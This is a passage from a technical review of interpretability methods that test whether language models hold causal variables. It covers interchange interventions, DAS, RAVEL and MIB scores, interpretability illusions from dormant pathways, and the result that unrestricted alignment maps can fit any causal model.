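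To get definite answers, the researchers generated sentences from partly artificial facts and trained a language model on them from scratch. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate how probable each related fact should be after an edit. As with the carry, they had an exact expected answer because they had written the rules that produced it. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones.

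### Separate storage or a coherent world

A defender of RAVEL can reply that the edit is meant to find out what a feature holds, and that Isolate was never meant to test whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. If the network answers "Japan" and "Europe", the feature evidently transferred the country without the continent, even though Japan is not in Europe. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that RippleEdits and MQuAKE deal with what follows from a fact, while RAVEL deals with separating attributes.

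The reply is convincing when RAVEL is used to locate attributes, but some researchers also present RAVEL as a test of knowledge editing. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which introduces a new type of sparse autoencoder, describes RAVEL as a measure of how useful an autoencoder is for targeted edits. It says that after an edit moves Paris to Japan, the correct result is for people there to still speak French. Whether someone editing a model would want that depends on the change they intend. Parisians would still speak French if Japan had just annexed the city, but not if it had always been Japanese.

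Isolate also has a problem when the aim is only to locate attributes. Suppose the network works out the continent from the country in its later layers. Editing a perfect feature for the country would then change the continent too, and Isolate would penalise the feature for this. The score treats separate storage as the right answer, but whether the network stores the two attributes separately is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

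Huang and colleagues interpret the rise in the country feature's Isolate score between layers 8 and 16 as the attributes gradually separating. But Isolate would also rise if the network worked out some of the other attributes from the country between those layers, because an early swap of the country would then change those attributes and a late one would not. An average over five attributes can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to plot the continent answers alone, layer by layer, and to compare them with the country answers after a swap of the continent. If the network derives the continent from the country, early swaps of the country should change the continent, but swaps of the continent should not change the country at any layer.

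## Multiple choice and addition: when the written algorithm may be wrong

The lookup model for cities doesn't specify how a network gets from a name to a fact, but the causal models for multiple choice and addition describe steps between the question and the answer. A network can answer correctly without going through those steps, and then there may be no feature that can be edited to produce the answers the causal model predicts.

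Both causal models come from MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. One of its two tracks tests how well a method can find a given variable inside a network. Its tasks cover RAVEL's cities, two-digit addition, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions from the ARC collection, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". For each task, the researchers wrote a causal model and prepared pairs of base and source prompts. They compared five ways of choosing what to swap: the full vector, DAS, and masks that select neurons, principal components or features of a sparse autoencoder.

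### Position first, then letter

The colour questions need no outside knowledge. A prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and lists four colours, each with a letter. The network has to output the right letter. The causal model does this in two steps:

1. Find the position of the right option, from 1 to 4.
2. Output the letter at that position.

The first step is only a table that gives the position for each prompt, so the causal model doesn't explain how the network matches "brown" to an option. The test checks whether the network stores the position before it fetches the letter.

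Muratore and Mathis describe a pair of prompts that separates the two variables, the correct option's position and its letter. The base is a question about the colour of coconuts, with options lettered X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is C. The source has options lettered K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so the answer is D. If a researcher swaps in the source's position, the expected answer is A, the letter of the base's fourth option. If the researcher swaps in the source's letter, the expected answer is D, although the base has no option D. An edit with no effect leaves the answer at C.

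Other pairs are less informative. The table keeps the coconut question as the base and adds two invented sources.

| Source prompt | Source's answer | Expected after swapping position | Expected after swapping letter | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters, fourth option right | A | A | A | C |
| New letters, second option right | B | C | B | C |
| New letters, fourth option right | D | A | D | C |

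A feature that held the letter would get a perfect score for position if all pairs were like the one in the top row, and so would an edit that did nothing if all pairs were like the one in the middle row. Mueller and colleagues use all three kinds of pair. With equal weight on each kind, moving the letter and doing nothing each pass one test in three and so score 33% for position. A random subspace also scored 33% for position in Muratore and Mathis's tests, on every network they tried.

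### Scores for position and letter

The researchers made the swaps at the last token of the prompt or at the letter of the correct option. The table shows IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The random baseline is from Muratore and Mathis, and the other rows are from Mueller and colleagues.

| Part swapped | Gemma 2 2B: position | Gemma 2 2B: letter | Llama 3.1 8B: position | Llama 3.1 8B: letter |
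|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 16 (31) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Mask over principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |

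The full-vector swap's 100% for the letter means little, because the network computes its output from the final token's vector after the last layer, and replacing that vector produces the source's answer. Position is the harder test, and DAS reached 93% and 91% on it in its best layers, compared with 77% and 68% for the full-vector swap.

The full vector's scores for position are still well above 33%, probably because in some middle layers the vector at the final token already holds the position but not yet the letter. This is clearest in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a smaller model, where the full-vector swap scored 99% for position in its best layer. That layer must come before the letter is ready, since a full swap once the letter is ready would move the letter instead. Position coming before letter fits the causal model.

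The colour questions have only about 100 training examples, and each score comes from a single run. When Muratore and Mathis repeated one of their own experiments three times, the results varied by about 0.9 points, so the gap between DAS and the full vector is reliable, but a difference of a point or two is not.

Muratore and Mathis also changed the labels after training. They took features for position from layer 17 of Gemma and tested them on questions labelled with lowercase letters, where the swaps worked every time. When only the source had digits as labels, the base took on the source's position in 92 to 96% of pairs. When only the base had digits, this fell to 45 to 49%, although the network answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. The feature evidently represents position rather than a particular letter, but the network seems to also rely on something else when it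 must answer with a digit. DAS gave similar results to their own method.

Mueller and colleagues used the same causal model for the easier of ARC's two sets of science questions. DAS scored 88% for position on Gemma and 84% on Llama, each in its best layer. The table in the causal model's first step leaves out much more of the computation for these questions, because choosing the right option takes some knowledge of science.

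For the sentences about Mary and John, the researchers derived part of the causal model from the network. The causal model predicts how strongly GPT-2 small favors "Mary" over "John" from two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. The researchers repeated earlier experiments on four attention heads, components that move information between tokens, and fitted a linear rule for combining the signals. Because the output is a number, they scored each method by mean squared error, where lower is better. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, while swapping the heads' full outputs had errors of 2.45 and 2.82, respectively.

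### The carry scores 35% and 65%

For addition, half of the sources are random. Mueller and colleagues chose the other half so that replacing the base's carry with the source's always changes the answer. For example, if the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71, the source's carry of 0 changes the base's answer from 92 to 82.

But 82 is also the source's own answer, so this pair can't distinguish a feature that holds the carry from one that holds the whole sum. If the other chosen pairs follow the same pattern, an edit that transfers the source's whole answer passes all of them and almost none of the random ones, scoring about 50%. An edit that does nothing passes about half of the random pairs and none of the chosen ones, scoring about 25%.

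| Part swapped | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Mask over neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| PSI | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

The random subspace scores the same as an edit that has no effect. On Llama, the full vector's best score is 45%, close to the 50% that an edit would get by moving the whole answer. DAS scores 20 points higher than the full vector, so its feature does more than move the whole answer. On Gemma, DAS does no better than the full vector, even in its best layer.

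The conference version of the MIB paper gives DAS a best score of 69% on Gemma, and the latest version gives 35%. The Llama column is the same in both. The table uses the latest figures, which Muratore and Mathis reproduced from the released code. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, gives the same figures. Even with the higher figure for Gemma, Mueller and colleagues described the results as poor and suggested that these networks may have no carry variable.

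### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score can mean the search missed the variable. This probably explains part of the low scores on Gemma, because all three masks beat DAS by at least eight points in their best layers, and PSI, Muratore and Mathis's method, beat it by eleven. A set of neurons or principal components also spans a linear subspace, so DAS could have found one just as good, unless its fixed number of dimensions was too small. Gemma also reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, which may make the carry harder to find at the two tokens searched (the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt).

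Alternatively, the network may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace captures. One team in the competition added a non-linear function to DAS. On Llama, this raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but the score for the carry stayed at 65%. This is only weak evidence against a non-linear carry, since the team's more flexible method has no reported score for addition. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

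The network may also add without using a carry, even though its activations contain information about one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that activations form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and that each cluster splits further according to the incoming carry. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which traces sums through Llama-3-8B-Instruct layer by layer, notes that its probes do not prove that the model uses such information or follows a carry procedure.

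Finally, the causal model may be right for some sums and wrong for others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. A language model generates the leading digits of a sum first, so it has to predict any carry into them. In three-digit sums, Mistral and Gemma usually got the hundreds digit right when the tens digits alone determined the carry. In 252 + 163, for example, 5 + 6 produces a carry whatever the ones digits are. The models often failed when the carry also depended on the ones digits, as in 256 + 142, where the tens digits add up to 9.

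The correctness filter removes sums that the network gets wrong, but a swap can create a harder sum than the one the network solved. For example, 52 + 43 is 95 and has no carry. If a researcher swaps in a carry of 1, the tens become 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the expected answer is 105. The network now has to carry into the hundreds, which the original sum did not require. An edit could move the carry correctly and still fail on such pairs.

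### Combining several causal models

If a causal model fits only some inputs, a researcher can use it for those and a different model for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without error. They wrote seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable. In three models the variable is one of the numbers, in another three it is the sum of two of them, and in the last it is the sum of all three.

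All these models give the correct total until a researcher makes a swap. Suppose the base is 2 + 5 + 4 and the source is 3 + 1 + 6. Swapping in the source's X + Y gives 4 + 4 = 8, swapping in its Y + Z gives 2 + 7 = 9, and swapping in its whole sum gives 10.

The researchers used DAS to look for each variable at every layer, across all the tokens of the prompt. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the whole sum was left. In between, the scores changed gradually, and none of the causal models with a separate number or a partial sum was fully accurate. X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because the network has access to X but not yet to Z when it processes Y.

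The whole-sum model scored 100% at every layer, but its expected answer is always the source's answer, so a subspace that moves everything passes. We therefore learn nothing from this model about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that no other model fits.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and applies a different causal model to each. In the paper's illustration, the size of X decides which:

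$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3 \\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6 \end{cases}$$

Here each P is the sum of the numbers in its subscript, and only the variable for the input's own group is active. In the experiments, the researchers did not choose the groups by hand. They used this procedure:

1. For each non-trivial causal model, swap its variable between every two inputs, in both directions. The pair gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps give the expected answer. With 1,000 inputs, this takes about a million swaps per model.
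2. Rank the inputs by their total score.
3. Add inputs to a group from the top of the ranking, and stop before the group's IIA falls below a chosen threshold, such as 90%.
4. Give the largest group to the causal model that produced it, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues define an explanation's strength as the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. A researcher can always get perfect accuracy by leaving every input to the trivial model, but the strength is then zero. At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the threshold was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

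A second task uses expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network can work outwards from the brackets, or it can first use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". The researchers wrote a causal model for each intermediate result on both routes and looked for them in layer 10. When they required every swap to succeed, no single model covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs. One combination of models covered 75%. Another, which combined a variable for the operator in front of X with a variable from the De Morgan route, covered 88%.

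Part of this gain is expected, because adding models gives each input more chances to fit one. The procedure also chooses the groups from the same swaps it uses to score them, and it counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. A combined model can therefore score 100% regardless of what happens when the base and the source belong to different groups. The result is a list of inputs, which is enough when there are only 64 or 1,000 of them, but with open-ended prompts a researcher would need a rule for assigning new inputs to groups.

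### Sorting inputs by where the swaps work

*Bucketing the Good Apples* adds a way of finding such a rule, and uses the groups to work out what is wrong with the causal model. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a feature for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Swap the feature between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the expected answer. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
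4. Train a classifier to predict whether an input belongs to the group, and test the prediction on new inputs.

The groups can show which variable is missing. In the logic task "(P and Q) or R", the feature with an IIA of 78% seemed to hold only R, which determines the answer when "P and Q" is false. Swaps also worked within the other group, where "P and Q" is true, because the answer is then true whatever R is. But a swap fails when the base comes from that group and the source's answer is false, because changing R cannot make the base's answer false.

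The researchers therefore added "P and Q" to the causal model and searched again. They found a nearly perfect feature for it in layer 7 and a partial one in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs using the partial feature, P was always false in the main group, which suggested splitting "P and Q" into its two parts. This gave them the full procedure from a causal model that had at first contained only the final answer. The result is also evidence for "(P and Q) or R" over "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which gives the same answer for every input. However, the researchers had designed the task and knew the values of P, Q and R, so they could easily recognise what separated the groups.

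A test on Gemma 2 2B Instruct uses prompts closer to ordinary text. Each prompt lists ten short statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The causal model resembles the one for multiple choice. It stores the position of the relevant statement and then fetches the name from that statement. The network answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, but after full-vector swaps at layer 15, only 24% of the pairs had a link.

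The swaps worked for statements near the beginning or end of the list. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and most questions about the fourth to the ninth fell outside it. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger had already seen this pattern by plotting the score for each position. The sorting method found the same pattern without anyone guessing first that position mattered.

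A classifier that used only the position of the statement picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 90%. One that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%, but its rule is harder to interpret. These results are more convincing than the 98% for cities that share a language, because the main group here contains four different positions. A swap between two of them should change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would fail.

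Both methods still need someone to propose the variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* acknowledges this and says that its experiments mostly involve one variable at a time, and that large groups may be harder to find when several variables interact. Neither paper applies its method to the carry in two-digit addition. If the failed swaps were mostly sums like 52 + 43, where the new carry has to pass through a 9, the network might well have a carry that it handles badly there. If the failures were spread evenly over all kinds of sums, that would suggest that the search had missed the carry or that the network has none.

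## High scores for the wrong reason

High scores can also mislead, because an edited network may give the expected answer without using the variable that the causal model names. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that even if a network and a causal model agree after every corresponding intervention, we still don't know where in the network each variable is. Researchers use DAS to locate the variables, but they train it only on whether the output is right.

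### A swap that opens an unused pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three neurons have the values x, 0 and x. Their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x, and the input reaches it only through the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected because that neuron has no effect on the output. They call the second neuron's direction dormant because that neuron could change the output but is always 0.

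Suppose the causal model has one variable, the number itself. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the expected answer after a swap is 5.

| Part swapped | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row gets the expected answer without touching the third neuron. Along this direction, the base and the source differ only because their first neurons differ. But the swap spreads that difference over both neurons, raising each by 2, and the second neuron passes it on to the output. For any base b and source s, the output is

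$$2\cdot\frac{s-b}{2} + b = s$$

so the IIA is 100%. The training loss of DAS is also the same for this direction as for the third neuron.

An Isolate test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the number encodes a city's country and a fourth neuron encodes its language, which the network outputs if the prompt asks about language. The base values are (1, 0, 1, 2) and the source values are (5, 0, 5, 6). Swapping the same direction gives (3, 2, 1, 2). The network now outputs 5 for the country and still outputs 2 for the language, so the Cause and Isolate scores are both perfect, even though the edit never changed the third neuron, which normally carries the country.

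### The repeated name in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. Here it expands 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, and a weight matrix then compresses these back to 768 numbers. The compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so there are many disconnected directions.

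In the Mary and John task, the network should output the name that is not repeated. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name, and the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal along a single direction, once in this MLP block and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The source was the same sentence with the two names in reverse order, so a successful swap makes the network output the repeated name.

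The test used a new sentence template with new names, objects and places. Besides IIA, it measured the percentage by which the swap reduced the network's preference for the right name, where preference is the difference in log-probability between the two names. A reduction of 100% means that on average no preference is left.

| Part swapped | MLP: reduction | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: IIA |
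|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole block does not help either, and even strengthens the preference slightly. In the residual stream, the effect survives both tests. (Every direction there affects some later component, so the researchers counted as disconnected whatever the three main heads that read the signal ignore.)

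The problem also occurs in subspaces with many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the IIA in the MLP block rose to 13%, but it fell to 2% when the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest and swapped them as their own directions. In the residual stream, the same change lowered the IIA only from 89% to 86%.

In another experiment, the researchers used DAS to train a direction in an MLP block with random weights. They added the change that the swap caused in this block's output to the real block's output. This reduced the preference even more than the swap in the trained block did. So such a direction can exist just because the block sits between the heads that send the signal and the heads that read it, whatever the block has learned.

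Makelov and colleagues also tested facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS could find a direction in an MLP block along which an edit changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the whole block had little effect. They then showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits to one layer's weights closely resemble an edit along a single direction. This may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

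### The reply from the developers of DAS

The Stanford group rejects the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as discoveries about how the network represents information.

Their first argument is that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), carries the number. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the neuron's direction perpendicular to them, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the genuine direction fails the test.

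This result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Makelov and colleagues scale back to length 1. Redoing the calculation with that scaling gives neuron values of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues expect the scaling to make the result worse. The suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both vectors reduce to it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

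The second argument concerns the size of the effect. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the other measure can change a lot without changing any answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the preference for the right name falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this task, so one block that removes half of the preference matters. That is reasonable, but anyone relying on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction.

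Wu and colleagues are most convincing about the facts, because DAS trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, and a direction that always returns the source's answer fits one pair perfectly. They would train a direction on many facts and test it on others. An Isolate question might also expose such a direction. If the direction pushes the network towards "Rome" whatever the question, the network will also answer wrongly when asked who designed the Eiffel Tower.

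The two groups agree on where the signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. They also traced the signal to the attention heads in that layer, where IIA rose from 11% in the layer's input to 69% in its output.

Wu and colleagues still disagree with Makelov and colleagues about whether a pathway that only a swap activates is part of how the network computes. Wu and colleagues compare the copying network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of which direction carries x is arbitrary in this network, because rotating the coordinates makes the suspicious direction the carrier instead of the old one. But they point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and they find it implausible that every MLP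 block along the way contains two signals that cancel almost exactly.

The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues, because a direction that works equally well in a random block can't be evidence of what GPT-2 has learned. The reply's main text does not discuss this experiment. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems from the titles, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.

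### A map that fits any causal model

Sutter and colleagues studied what happens if a researcher replaces the rotation in DAS with any invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map. The edited vector is then

$$h = \phi^{-1}\Big(m \odot \phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (1-m)\odot\phi(h_{\text{base}})\Big)$$

where m is 1 for the coordinates that belong to the variable and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

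Their theorem states that for every causal model H of a task and every network N that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree on every swap:

$$\forall H, N \;\; \exists\, \phi \;\; \forall b, s: \quad N^{\phi}_{b\leftarrow s} = H_{b\leftarrow s}$$

The superscript shows which map the swap uses. The IIA is then 100%, and the same holds for swaps of several variables at once. Let f(x) be the network's activations at a given layer on input x, and g(h) the answer that the remaining layers produce from activations h. The assumptions are:

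1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always have different activations, so f(x) = f(x′) only if x = x′. This holds at every layer.
3. At every layer and for every answer y, there is some h with g(h) = y, and no other answer is equally probable.
4. The network has room for the causal model. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the causal model, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
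5. The network answers every unedited input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The carry in 17 + 25 shows how the proof works. The activations are different for every sum, so φ can recover the whole sum from them, putting the carry in one coordinate and everything else in the others. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 gives coordinates that describe 17 + 25 with a carry of 0. No real prompt produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused vector that makes the network answer 32, such as one very close to the network's activations on 20 + 12. There are always enough unused vectors, because only countably many swaps are possible and uncountably many vectors lead to any given answer. The map then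 does the arithmetic, and the network only has to be able to output 32.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained curved maps, built from invertible neural networks, and compared them with rotations.

In the hierarchical equality puzzle, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. With curved maps, the scores for the two causal models with equalities were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed where the network computes the equalities. The untrained networks that scored over 80% did so on pairs the map had not seen in training. Since the objects are random numbers, the map had not memorised them and must have learned something about equality itself.

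A second puzzle uses three equality checks, P, Q and R. The output is true if "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". The researchers trained one network to compute the two parts of the first rule in its second layer, and another to do the same for the second rule, so the correct causal model of each network was known. With a rotation applied to that layer, the correct model scored about 100% in each network, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With a curved map, the wrong model scored almost as well as the correct one.

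They also used the name task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a family with published checkpoints from throughout training. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. With a curved map, the IIA was close to 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, so they do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. In the largest model, a curved map with eight layers gave an IIA of nearly 100% at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With rotations, the IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

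The training and test sentences in this experiment differed but could share names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer find an alignment that worked on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the curved map still scored 100% and the rotation did fairly well.

An Isolate test does not reliably catch a map that computes the answers itself. In the equality puzzle, some swaps changed only the left equality and others only the right, so the map had to change one variable without changing the other. It did so even on untrained networks. The theorem also covers RAVEL's lookup model, because the answers that should stay the same are just additional expected answers for φ to produce. A map that could read the question might also take a shortcut like the one available to HyperDAS.

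RAVEL does make the task harder in one respect, because it edits one token that usually comes before the question, whereas the theorem's map can use everything in a layer, including the question. The same edited vector must then lead to "Japan" when the question is about the country and "French" when it is about the language. The third assumption guarantees a vector for each answer, but not a single vector that produces both. Sutter and colleagues did not test this case.

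### Why the criterion needs a limit on the map

A high IIA is therefore evidence for a causal model only if the researcher has restricted the alignment map. Otherwise, every causal model of the task could get the same score, so the score would not favor any of them. If the map is restricted to a rotation, a high score supports the claim that the network holds the variable in a linear subspace.

A map restricted to rotations can miss some variables, because networks do not store everything linearly. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", where a simple map may miss a variable the network does store, but a map flexible enough to find it may also create one that isn't there. Their Pythia results seem to favour rotations, whose scores followed the model's accuracy, but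 they say they cannot formally justify this intuition and recommend deciding case by case.

Linear maps can also create variables, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that connect unrelated features of a network to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An Isolate question about gender might detect this feature if swapping it also changed the pronoun that the network uses for the subject. The risk of creating such features was greater with a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear transformation. *Parasite Features* still recommends trying more expressive maps, together with harder tests, when simple maps fail.

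### Higher scores on the 2025 leaderboard

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, the competition based on the MIB benchmark, gives an idea of how this affects published scores. Only one team entered the part about finding causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a curved function, tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also puts them through a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues report the following IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

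| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with tanh and extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Multiple choice: position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains for cities are large, and an edit that moved everything or nothing could not produce them. Even if every answer were right on the half of the prompts where the answer should change, a total of 79% for the country would require 58% on the half where it should stay the same.

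The method may still have learned the country from the training examples, so Arad and colleagues ask for more controls. There are some reasons to think the gains are partly real. The more flexible method did no better on cities than the simpler one, and the simpler one did not improve the carry. The extra network is also active only during training, so it may just help DAS find better directions. A test on new names might have helped settle this. MIB has one for the Mary and John sentences, but the team did not enter that task.

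### Which checks catch which errors

Testing a map on new entities and templates can show that it has memorised its training data. New names were enough to show this for the curved map on the untrained Pythia model, and new facts would probably show it for the directions that DAS trained on one pair. But the test doesn't catch all misleading high scores. The curved map in the equality puzzle worked on objects that weren't in its training data, and the MLP direction in GPT-2 got its 46.7% on a new template with new names.

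The curved map and the MLP direction both fail a comparison with a random network. If a method scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is not evidence of anything the network has learned. For a curved map, the researcher can make this comparison with an untrained copy of the whole network. For the MLP direction, randomising only the block under study was more informative, because the rest of the network still had to send and read the signal. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because training also gives a network new structure that a flexible map could exploit.

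The third check is whether the edited activations stay within their normal range. In the copying network, the swap raises the second neuron to 2, although it is 0 on every real input. Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. Normally, the MLP block's output hardly differed between the two name orders along the direction that the later heads read. After the swap, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

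However, leaving the normal range is common and often does no harm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal state outside that range. It calls the change harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In the copying network, raising the first neuron to 3 would be harmless if the second stayed at 0. Measuring distance from the normal range isn't enough to distinguish harmless changes from pernicious ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeed for the right reason, so it is hard to check any method for identifying them.

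A curved map could even pass this check, because φ⁻¹ can output a vector very close to one that a real prompt produces, such as the vector for 20 + 12.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example of this check. The study edits activations in Google's Gemma 3 to find out how the model arrives at the confidence it states in its answers. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the unedited ones (1 means the same direction), and their lengths changed by at most 10%. Swapping the vector at one token in layer 25 restored 24.3% of the effect on confidence, while swapping it at the next token restored none, even though the vector there had moved about as far from normal.

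This comparison is good evidence that the effect is more than general disruption, but it can't rule out a dormant pathway. If a vector of length 100 moves by 5 along a direction that is normally 0, its cosine similarity with the original is still 0.999. To rule one out, a researcher would have to check the range of values along the directions that later layers read.

Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction in the residual stream. They calculated which direction would most change the attention of the three heads that read the signal. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also measured what each earlier component adds along the DAS direction, and only the heads already known to send the signal added something different for the two name orders. This is stronger evidence than the IIA of 74.8%, but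 it was possible only because earlier research had identified the heads that send and read the signal.

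## Stories and restaurant reviews: writing a causal model for natural text

The checks against misleading scores all assume that the researcher knows what the edited network should answer. For 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0, the researcher can calculate the answer. But if the base is a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, and the edit replaces good food with bad, it is unclear how many stars the network should predict. Some researchers avoid this problem by using text simple enough for a rule to determine the answer. Others have paid people to rewrite the text, or accepted any continuation that fits the edited situation.

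### Who knows what is in the cup

Prakash and colleagues studied how a language model tracks what story characters believe. They wrote a set of very short stories called CausalToM (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think). In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup.

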